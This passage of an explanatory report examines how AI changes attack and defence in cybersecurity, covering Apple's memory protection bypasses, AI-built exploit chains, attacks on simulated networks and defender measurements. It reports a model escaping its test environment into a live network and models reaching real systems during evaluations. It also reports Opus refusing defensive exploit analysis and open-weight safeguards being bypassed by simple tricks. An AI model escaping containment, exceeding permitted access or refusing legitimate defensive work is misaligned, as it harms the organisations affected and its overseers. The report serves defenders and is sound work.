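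Both flaws were at points where the sandbox deliberately lets requests through. A sandbox must allow some requests or the page won't work, so its maker has to decide which ones the page's process needs, remove the others and check the remaining ones carefully. Removing a request stops attackers from using it to reach any flaw.

### Apple's memory protection and how researchers got past it

In September 2025 Apple introduced a protection against memory errors that uses both the iPhone's software and its chip. As Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains, the software that hands out memory keeps different types of data apart, which makes it hard for an attacker to place one type where the program expects another. The chip protects smaller pieces of memory with secret tags, and a program can use a piece only if it presents the matching tag.

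Neighbouring pieces of memory have different tags, so the chip blocks a write that runs past the end of one piece into the next. The system changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, so the chip also blocks access through leftover references to the old contents. In both cases the system can then shut down the app. The protection is always on and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes.

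Apple's team of attackers tried to defeat the system from 2020 to 2025. They took exploit chains that others had used against iPhones and tried to make them work again on protected devices. When a flaw in a chain no longer worked, they tried a different one in its place. They also tried newer flaws that they thought most likely to survive the protection. Apple reports results for six of the real chains, and the team couldn't rebuild any of them.

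This is a much better test than counting repaired flaws, because it lets the attacker replace one flaw with another. Apple adds that the few memory errors that survive are of little use to attackers, so breaking one step often makes the whole chain unusable and forces them to start again with new flaws. In the earlier example, a protection that leaves only one of the ten flaws usable also makes repairs worthwhile again, because repairing that flaw breaks the link.

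But Apple was testing its own product, and the real chains all came from attackers who had never had to deal with the protection. The security firm Calif got past it on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. One of its researchers found the flaws on 25 April 2026, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit used two flaws to give an ordinary user root access while the kernel's memory protection was on. Calif believes it was the first public kernel exploit for a Mac with this hardware.

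The team worked with Mythos Preview, which found the flaws quickly because they were familiar types, then helped build the exploit. Calif gives its human experts more of the credit for bypassing the protection, which was too new for the model to bypass reliably on its own. The chain started from an account on the machine, so it covers only the last of the three links in a browser attack. Even so, a small team took only a week to bypass a protection that Apple took five years to build.

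In October Calif demonstrated a longer chain on an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presents demonstrations from Hexacon, a security conference in Paris, in which attacks arrive through the messaging apps Signal and iMessage. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that the attack used a series of flaws and infected the phone through a PDF file. The result was a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions and gives whoever installed it control of the phone. It survived a restart, which no jailbreak for current Apple hardware had done since iOS 9, according to WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026).

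iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* confirms that the jailbreak got past the memory protection, and reports that Apple responded with an update. In November AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) described a demonstration in which a jailbreak persisted after an update to iOS 27.2. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off features attackers often use, was on at the time. This doesn't prove that Apple's repair failed, since an update can prevent new infections without removing an old one. It does mean that neither the memory protection nor Lockdown Mode is a guarantee.

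Apple's stated aim was to make such attacks far more expensive for companies that already spend millions of dollars on them, and it never claimed to have made memory errors harmless. The two bypasses came from specialists, and there is no public count of the attackers who tried and gave up, so the protection's equivalent of the 5% in the example is unknown.

### Exploit chains built by AI

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in April 2026 covered a wider range of protections. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company's main concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine those into complete attack chains, which worried it more than the model's ability to find flaws.

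Carlini and colleagues report very different results from one target to another:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox | 181 working exploits, compared with two for the earlier Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts |
| Web browsers | Exploits for every major browser, including one that combined four flaws to escape two sandboxes |
| Linux, starting from an ordinary account | Nearly a dozen chains of two to four flaws that led to root |
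| Linux, starting from another computer | Many flaws, but no working exploit after several thousand scans |

The Firefox figure covers only the first link, since the test left out the sandbox and other protections, so it doesn't show that the model could break into Firefox at will. In the browser results, the model could sometimes build the later links too, though people worked with it on the most serious chain, in which a web page gave the attacker write access to the operating system's kernel.

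The two Linux rows are the most useful comparison because the program and the model are the same. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's several layers of protection for the model's failure from outside. An outsider can also only send data and see what comes back, while someone with an account can run programs, observe how the kernel responds and combine several small flaws. An operator who keeps strangers from running code on a machine therefore removes one link and makes the later links harder.

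None of this shows that Linux is safe from remote attack by AI. The jump from two to 181 in Firefox happened between two models from the same company, and stronger models have come out since April. A later model might be able to exploit a flaw that Mythos Preview failed to exploit.

A defender may assume that a protection applies when it doesn't, as happened with FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw there and, without help, built an exploit that anyone on the internet could use to take complete control of a server that shares files through NFS. Operating systems have standard protections against this common kind of flaw. But the setting FreeBSD's developers had chosen for one of them didn't cover the flawed function, and FreeBSD doesn't use another, which puts the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory.

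Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the flaw unexploitable from reading the code, and that they learned otherwise only because the model built an exploit. Mozilla is still right to repair memory errors without proving that attackers could use them. But attempting an exploit is a good way to test a protection, because it can reveal a gap in one that seems complete. Developers can also check coverage directly by having their build tools list every function that a protection leaves out.

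### Protections that depend on expensive labour

Carlini and colleagues distinguish hard barriers from protections that make an exploit tedious to build but not impossible. The tedious kind worked because skilled people were scarce and expensive, and got bored. A model gets through tedious steps quickly, and Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. The distinction helps in choosing a barrier because Carlini and colleagues expect protections that rely mainly on tedium to become much weaker, and hard barriers to keep their value.

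The earlier numbers show how misleading friction can be. Suppose that one protection makes all ten flaws at a link ten times as hard to use, so that each works with probability 0.03 instead of 0.3. Another does nothing about two of the flaws but makes the other eight unusable. If attackers then get AI that does the extra work at almost no cost, the chance of getting through the whole chain changes like this:

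| Protection at one link | While labour is expensive | Once labour is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Makes every flaw ten times as hard to use | 25% | 92% |
| Makes eight of the ten flaws unusable | 48% | 48% |

A defender who compares protections while skilled labour is expensive will choose the wrong one, because a protection that only slows attackers down will look stronger than it is. The defender can avoid this by asking whether the protection would still stop an attacker with unlimited patience and free expert help. Scrambling the names in a program fails this test, and so does relying on an exploit being so delicate that it takes a month to tune. Freezing JavaScript prototypes passes, because no amount of work lets an attacker change a frozen object, though the attacker may still find a flaw in the freezing mechanism.

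Many protections fall somewhere in between. Address randomisation, which hides where the kernel keeps its code and data, adds another link to the chain that the attacker needs another flaw to get through. Carlini and colleagues list it among the hard barriers, but several of their own chains got past it by first using a different flaw to find the locations. In one case no memory error was necessary, because the kernel exposed an address by design.

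An extra link is worth less as attackers improve. If an attacker gets through each link half the time, adding a fourth link lowers the chance of success from 12.5% to about 6%. If the attacker gets through each link 97% of the time, it lowers the chance only from 91% to 89%. If a software maker relies on many mediocre layers of defense, they may all weaken at once when a better AI model comes out.

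Besides adding work, memory tags can make an attacker risk failure and detection. With 16 possible tags, a blind guess is right about 6% of the time, and an attack that needs two correct guesses works about once in 256 attempts. Each wrong guess can crash an app on the victim's phone and leave a record, which gives defenders a chance to notice the attack. AI can't improve these odds by practising elsewhere, because the tags on the victim's phone are different. This protection works only while the tags stay secret. Apple cites research showing that attackers could discover the tags on Google's Pixel phones by exploiting the way the chip works ahead on instructions it expects to need. Apple says it designed its own chip to prevent that.

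### Which link to choose

A software maker should start with the goal it most wants to deny attackers, list the routes to that goal, and look for a step that all the routes share. If it can remove every way through that step, as Mozilla did with the prototypes, it should usually do that before fixing flaws elsewhere. It still has to fix flaws that attackers are using, because a redesign may take months and protects no one until it is finished.

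It is sensible to put strong barriers at two links rather than one, because any barrier may have a gap. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past each of the two barriers and the third link is open, the whole chain has about a 0.25% chance of success, provided the barriers fail independently. If two sandboxes rely on the same kernel, one kernel flaw may defeat both, and the second sandbox then adds almost nothing against an attacker who can exploit that flaw.

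Operators choose devices, settings and permissions, though they can't redesign a browser. They can replace the most exposed phones and computers with ones that have hardware memory protection. They can also open untrusted files in a disposable virtual machine that holds nothing valuable. This limits what an attacker gains from the first link, whichever flaw it exploits, although the virtual machine's own boundary may have flaws.

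Removing unnecessary permissions takes even less work. An operator can do it in an afternoon, without waiting for the software's maker or knowing which flaws the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues described in detail two Linux exploits that need permission to change network settings, which most well-secured machines don't give to ordinary users. An operator who had withheld that permission would have been safe from both exploits, even without the fixes. Operators still need to install updates, because Anthropic had other exploits of similar complexity that needed no special permission.

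## Stopping an intrusion partway

An attacker who takes over one computer in a company usually doesn't yet have what they came for. They may want customer records, which are stored on another machine and which the first computer's user may not have permission to open. The attacker has to cross the network to reach them, and this gives the company several chances to interrupt the attack, even if only the software's maker can repair the flaw that let the attacker in.

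### From a laptop to the customer records

In the kill chain paper of 2011, five of the seven stages cover getting into a machine and staying there. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI attackers, gives more space to what intruders do next: they collect credentials (passwords and anything else that proves who a user is), gain higher privileges and move to other machines. An operator can group the whole intrusion into four stages: entry, stolen credentials, movement between machines, and theft or damage.

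Suppose a clerk at the accounting firm from the earlier example opens an infected attachment. The attacker's program now runs on the clerk's laptop with the clerk's permissions. That morning a technician logged in to the same laptop to fix a printer, and the technician's credentials are still in its memory. The attacker copies them, logs in to the server that holds the customer records, and downloads everything. A software flaw may have helped with the first step, but the later steps used a real account and ordinary features, so no patch would have prevented them.

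| Stage | Limits to set in advance | What should raise an alarm | How to cut access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Remove services that strangers don't need to reach, and require a second proof of identity at login | A document that starts a command program, or a login from an unfamiliar place | Disconnect the machine and end the user's sessions |
| Stolen credentials | Keep powerful accounts off ordinary machines | A program that reads stored passwords, or any use of a decoy account | Change the passwords and cancel the login tokens |
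| Movement | Block connections between laptops, and put valuable servers on a separate network | An account that logs in to machines it has never used | Disable the account and close the link between networks |
| Theft or damage | Let each account read only the data it needs, and keep backups offline | Unusually large downloads, or thousands of files changing at once | Block outgoing traffic and disconnect the storage |

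The limits work even when nobody notices the attack. If the technician's account had worked only on laptops, the stolen credentials wouldn't have opened the server. In many companies, the most dangerous credentials belong to the administrators of Active Directory, the Windows service that stores accounts and controls who can log in where. An intruder who takes it over can log in to nearly every machine, so its administrators should have a separate computer for that work.

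*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the middle stages of an attack were once the best place to stop it. The team modeled nine kinds of attack, dividing each into the 14 categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect on one kind of attack, and AI models playing the part of experts estimated it for the rest. AI seemed to help most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage. The team advised against using its exact numbers for decisions. Tests in 2026 have since shown AI carrying out two of the middle stages, stealing credentials and moving between machines, without help.

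### Ten minutes to detect, two hours to respond

After an alarm, the attack continues until a person or a program disconnects a machine, disables an account or closes a connection. This breaks a link in the attack chain only if it happens before the intruder reaches the next stage.

Suppose that the accounting firm detects an intruder ten minutes after entry and takes another two hours to respond. One intruder moves on to the next stage every 30 minutes, and another moves on once a day:

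| Event | Fast intruder | Slow intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the clerk's laptop | Monday, 12:00 | Monday, 12:00 |
| Sets off an alarm | 12:10 | 12:10 |
| Steals the technician's credentials | 12:30 | Planned for Tuesday, 12:00 |
| Logs in to the server | 13:00 | Planned for Wednesday, 12:00 |
| Starts copying records | 13:30 | Planned for Thursday, 12:00 |
| Loses access to the laptop | 14:10 | 14:10 |

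The firm stops the slow intruder with almost 22 hours to spare. The fast intruder has been copying records for 40 minutes when the firm disconnects the laptop, and disconnecting it may not end the theft. If the server accepts connections from elsewhere, the intruder can keep using the technician's credentials until someone changes the password. The responders therefore have to trace where the intruder went, which takes longer with each stage the intruder reaches.

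Better detection would hardly help the firm against the fast intruder. Even with an instant alarm, the firm would disconnect the laptop at 14:00, half an hour after the copying began. To stop this intruder before the credentials are stolen, the firm has to respond within 20 minutes of the alarm. If it has reliably separated the server from the laptops, it can take longer, because the intruder has to find another way to reach the server.

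Real intruders don't keep to a timetable. Suppose instead that an intruder is equally likely to move on at any moment and takes m minutes on average. If detection takes D minutes and response takes R, the chance that the firm finishes before the intruder's next move is

e^(−(D + R)/m)

| Detection and response | Intruder averages 30 minutes | Intruder averages a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, then two hours | 1% | 91% |
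| One minute, then two hours | 2% | 92% |
| Ten minutes, then one minute | 69% | 99% |

A one-minute response has to be automatic, and automatic responses also act on false alarms. If false alarms disconnect 20 laptops a week for half an hour each, the firm loses ten hours of work a week, which it may accept, but a false alarm that disconnects the server on the last day of the tax year leaves all its customers unable to do their accounts. A reasonable compromise is to let software isolate laptops and end staff sessions automatically, but have a person approve anything that would stop a shared server.

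That person needs authority to disconnect systems. Otherwise, some of the two hours may be spent finding a manager who will agree to take a system offline. The firm can avoid that delay by agreeing beforehand what the person on duty may disconnect. It can then measure the remaining response time in a drill, by having a colleague set off a harmless alarm without warning and timing how long the machine stays connected.

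A two-hour response also requires someone to be on duty. If the slow intruder enters at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody reads the alarms until 9:00 on Monday, the response ends at 11:00 on Monday. By then the intruder has had the technician's credentials since Saturday and has been on the server since Sunday evening. An AI agent can attack at any hour of the week, and a team that works 40 hours a week is absent for 76% of those hours.

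### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI can get through such a sequence. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model may attack freely. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's network, with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

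*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind these ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose as the models used more computing, with no sign of a limit. No model in AISI's tests finished either range until April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

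Small improvements at each step matter a lot in a long attack chain, because the chances of success multiply. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need about a 96% chance of success at each step to finish the chain three times in ten, and about 98% to finish it six times in ten.

These networks had no security staff and few defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

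AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The company keeps its corporate, management and research accounts in three separate Active Directory systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each machine runs endpoint protection software that looks for malicious activity. AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find.

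The models began with a machine on the network but no company account. They had to obtain the password hash of the research system's main administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in place of the password itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

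| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off both models' safeguards, so people using the public versions might not get the same help.

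Hardening the network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But hardening failed against the next generation of models. Irregular, an outside tester, measured a similar jump between the same two generations. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on a set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

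Some of Zero Energy's defences were weaker than a careful company's would be. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets in memory, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked any updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first taking over the outward-facing machines. This removed a link from the attack chain, and a real operator could easily make a similar mistake.

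Zero Energy's endpoint protection was automatic, and no person or AI responded to its alarms. The test therefore can't show whether a security team would have stopped the attack, but the timings suggest that one might have. If an alarm had gone off ten minutes into the fastest run and the response had taken two hours, the team would have finished about three hours before the model reached its goal. This assumes that an alarm would have gone off that early and that the response would have removed the intruder completely. The models also had no reason to hurry or avoid detection, and a real attacker might tell them to do both.

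An attacker can also try again. Suppose a team catches and removes 90% of such intrusions. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts at $168 each spends $1,680 and has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The team can improve its odds by finding out how each intruder got in and closing that route before the next attempt.

Operators can use the same models on their own networks. Over two weeks, AISI had several models search a test copy of its research platform for faulty settings, and it found and fixed several real problems. An outsider would have had to gain access to the platform before starting such a search.

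### Attack and defence in the same contest

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes a different experiment, in which AI agents both attacked and defended in 23 contests on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with flaws in them. Each team had one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The defending agent had the administrator password for its own machine, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's address.

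The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and the opponent never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

When downtime is ignored, defenders succeeded 54.3% of the time and attackers 28.3%. If the two roles were equally likely to succeed, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The defenders' lead disappears when they must also keep their services running, because 14 of the 25 teams that patched something lost points for downtime. Agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with a flaw, such as those for remote login.

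Balassone and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to show that. The gap between 28.3% and 23.9% is compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for the defenders to a 22-point lead for the attackers. The comparison also depends on what counts as success, because a defender gets credit in the second row for repairing a single flaw even if the attacker enters through another.

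The individual match results show that this credit may mean little. Opponents got into eight of the 25 machines where the defender had patched something and five of the 21 where the defender had patched nothing. Some of the patches may have come after the break-in, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to attack and to patch. Still, these matches show no sign that patching one flaw kept attackers out.

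The attackers did much worse at the later stages. Of the 13 that got in, six captured an ordinary user's secret file and only one captured the administrator's. The short time limit probably explains much of the drop, since an attacker that needed 20 minutes for the last step would have run out of time.

The contest also left out most of what makes it hard to stop an intruder in a company. Each team had a single machine, so nobody had to move between machines or work out where an intruder had gone. The defenders knew that an attack was under way, whereas a company's security team has to detect one among thousands of harmless events. There were no staff whose odd but legitimate behaviour could cause false alarms. People also stepped in to redirect some of the agents. The most useful result for an operator is therefore the damage done by hasty repairs. If an automatic defender breaks a service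 more than half the time it fixes something, it needs tight limits on what it may change.

### Intrusions in real networks

Some real attackers already move through the early stages faster than a person can respond. The Help Net Security article on Mandiant's 2026 data reports that the group that breaks in hands off access to another group in 22 seconds. A security team that takes two hours to respond therefore starts after the second group has arrived. If the team dismisses the first alarm as minor, it may then face a much more serious intruder.

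AI now carries out much of this work in some attacks. Booz Allen Hamilton cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of a large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. It also describes what it calls the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a model found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. These accounts show that AI can complete an intrusion outside a simulation. They don't show how often defenders stop one, because many failed attempts never become news.

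In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the known break-ins used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. Operators can prevent such reuse by cancelling old passwords and keys, without waiting for a vendor to fix its software.

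The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, published a similar assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combine cheap models with software that professional testers built to find weaknesses. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

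The NCSC wrote that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, because none of the weaknesses were new. It also described the attacks as noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Both points favour operators, but the agency can judge only the attacks that somebody noticed, so it may have missed quiet ones that got past good defences. Many organisations also don't follow good practice, and a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now let an attacker in within minutes.

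A noisy intrusion helps only an operator who responds quickly, and the NCSC doubts that AI can take over this job yet. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. Crashing a machine is a more serious mistake for an operator, who has to answer to customers, than for an attacker, who can move on to another target. The downtime in Balassone and colleagues' contests is an example, although newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

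A week after its reassuring statement, the NCSC published a post with a much more urgent title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. AISI released the Zero Energy results on the same day. The statement and the post are compatible, because the attacks the NCSC had seen relied largely on cheap open models, while two of the strongest models available compromised Zero Energy with their safeguards off.

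Attackers may soon have something comparable. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. If that gap holds, then in the first half of 2027 anyone could download a model capable of attacking a network like Zero Energy. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat their recent jumps, but an operator that needs a year to separate its networks and remove old administrator accounts can't safely plan on a longer delay.

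## Judging whether the advantages hold for a particular system

An operator that needs a year to reorganise its network is in a far worse position than a browser maker that can update most of its users in three days, even if the same people attack both. General claims about attackers and defenders are of little use to either. A defender can judge how far the three advantages hold for a particular system by answering five questions, each with a number.

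### Five measurements

| Question | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched the code first, and with what model? | Months between the defender's full search and the day anyone could download an equally good model | Attackers had such a model first, or two searches of the code found mostly different flaws |
| How much of the code can the defender change? | Share of the software strangers can reach that the defender can repair without waiting for anyone else | The most exposed program belongs to somebody else |
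| What share of changes does somebody review? | Reviewed changes as a share of all changes, multiplied by the reviewer's recall on the project's own past flaws | Large or urgent changes skip review |
| How long do fixes take to reach users? | Days from the moment outsiders can read a fix until 90% of machines run it, and the share that never do | Nobody knows which machines are out of date |
| Does a barrier cover every route? | Number of routes to the most valuable target that avoid the barrier | Nobody has tried to get around it |

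Measures of these advantages can overstate them. A scan of only the riskiest files can miss flaws elsewhere, and a clean result from last year's model is poor evidence about what attackers will find this year. A company may be able to change 95% of its software but not its public login server, the part that matters most. If a team reviews 90% of its changes and its reviewer finds 75% of the flaws in them, review stops about two-thirds of new flaws, assuming flaws are spread evenly across changes. The share is lower if the unreviewed changes contain more flaws, as rushed emergency repairs may.

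Averaging the five results into a score would be a mistake. Searching, repairing, reviewing and updating all reduce the number of flaws that attackers can use, and a bad result on one can waste a good result on another. For example, a software maker that finds nearly every flaw achieves little if its users don't install the fixes. A barrier limits what attackers can do with the flaws that remain, so it can protect a defender who does badly on the other four.

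### Whether defenders have better AI

A defender is more likely to search first if it has the better model. Louis Nyffenegger argues in his March 2026 essay for PentesterLab that defenders usually do. Teams that sell exploits must keep their targets secret, so they can't send their work to an AI company, and many of them work on networks with no internet connection. They are therefore limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A company searching its own code doesn't need to hide its target, so it can use whatever model is best.

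This plausibly describes firms that sell secret exploits, but it doesn't fit most criminals. Martin reports that the NCSC attributes attackers' falling costs partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller lets its customers use a company's closed model without opening an account with that company. The reseller might see the attack, but a gang that uses a published flaw to collect a ransom loses little if it does. The AI company's safeguards still apply, so the gang may not be able to use all of the model's capabilities.

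AI companies have also tried to give defenders a lead. In April Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say GLM-5.3 ended that lead. They found that this open-weight model can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. They work for Anthropic and were judging a competitor's model, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The lead had lasted about five months, and only for invited defenders.

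Other measurements of how far open-weight models lag give similar figures. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, downloadable since November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete AISI's hardest one.

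A lag of a few months in model capability can matter a great deal. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July test in which models had to write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8. With their safeguards off, the leading closed models were able to run code of their own choosing for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model tested, did so for none. Nyffenegger is right that an exploit seller who has to use open-weight models is at a disadvantage in this work.

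But a lead is useful only to a defender who can get fixes installed before it ends. Suppose a maker has a five-month lead and takes three months to search its code and fix what it finds. If its users install the fixes within three days, they are safe nearly two months before the lead ends. If they install updates only twice a year, some will still be running the flawed version four months after attackers get an equally good model.

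### What small models can find

The lead would also be worth less if a weak model could find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws, so it has an interest in showing that Anthropic's model isn't essential. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, spotted the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw.

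The eight models did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. To find it, a model has to notice that a comparison gives the wrong answer when two numbers are very far apart. Only one model worked out the whole mechanism, and another called the code robust. Vidoc, another security firm, got similarly uneven results with larger models. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

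Critics replied that Fort had removed the hardest part of the task. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the models were told which code to examine and given hints about the flaw. A reader commenting on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* added that the models had a serious problem with false alarms. At another critic's suggestion, Fort had given six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs.

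In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort called these tests "toy experiments" and pointed to the previously unknown flaws that AISLE's full system had found in curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. Those discoveries are real, but the full system uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's, and surrounds them with software that chooses which code to examine and checks the results. Its record therefore supports Fort's broader claim that the surrounding system matters as much as the model, but doesn't show that a cheap model can search a large program alone.

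Fort's experiment is a better guide to attacks based on published fixes than to the search for zero-days. Fort's models were told which function to examine, and an attacker can learn the same thing by reading a fix. An attacker looking for a zero-day has to choose among thousands of functions and discard many false alarms. Better AI therefore gives a defender a larger advantage in finding unknown flaws than in protecting users once a fix is public.

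The best model may also refuse to help defenders. The security company eShard reports that Anthropic's Opus refused to analyse an exploit that abuses the Linux kernel's encryption service, as Copy Fail does, although it had done such work months earlier. A model running on eShard's own hardware, which cost less than €30,000, produced the analysis within a minute. Open-weight models refuse less often, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. A security team that relies on a closed model should keep an open-weight one ready and should find out, before an intrusion, what the closed model refuses.

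### A browser maker, a hospital and a library

The same five questions give very different answers for three imaginary but typical defenders:

| | Browser maker | Hospital with an old scanner | Volunteer-maintained library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searched first? | The maker, with one of the best models | Nobody on the hospital's side | Often an outsider, who then reports the flaws |
| Code the defender can change | Nearly all | None of the scanner's | All |
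| Changes reviewed | All | Only changes to the hospital's own settings | Most, by one or two people |
| Time until 90% of machines have a fix | Three days after release | Never, for the scanner | Unknown |
| Barrier on every route | A sandbox, with gaps where it lets requests through | Possible, if the hospital builds it | None, unless the programs that use the library add one |

**The browser maker** can use all three advantages. It has the staff to act on what a search finds, and the five-month lead gives it enough time to do so. It is most exposed between publishing a fix in its source code and releasing the new version. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox from fixes that hadn't yet reached users, at about $1,000 each. Cutting that delay from two weeks to two days would protect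 the maker's users more than paying for another search of the code.

A hospital has a body scanner whose control computer runs an old version of Windows that Microsoft no longer fixes, and the scanner's maker forbids any changes. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, would probably call the hospital a trailing-edge organisation, one that relies on old software, has too few security staff and installs patches slowly. They contrast such organisations with leading-edge ones such as Google, which expect to be attacked and can change their systems quickly.

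Trailing-edge organisations are common. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Some businesses without an update policy surely have automatic updates, so the first figure may understate how quickly businesses install them.

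Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect was often a reasonable bet. Attacks took skilled people, who were scarce, could be arrested, and had more profitable targets to choose from. Suppose an attack on the hospital costs $5,000 in expert labour and has a 5% chance of earning a $50,000 ransom. The expected ransom is $2,500, which is less than the attack costs, so the attacker wouldn't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the same attack makes an average profit of $2,300, although the hospital is no easier to break into than before. To make the attack unprofitable again, the hospital would have to reduce the attacker's chance of success to below 0.4%.

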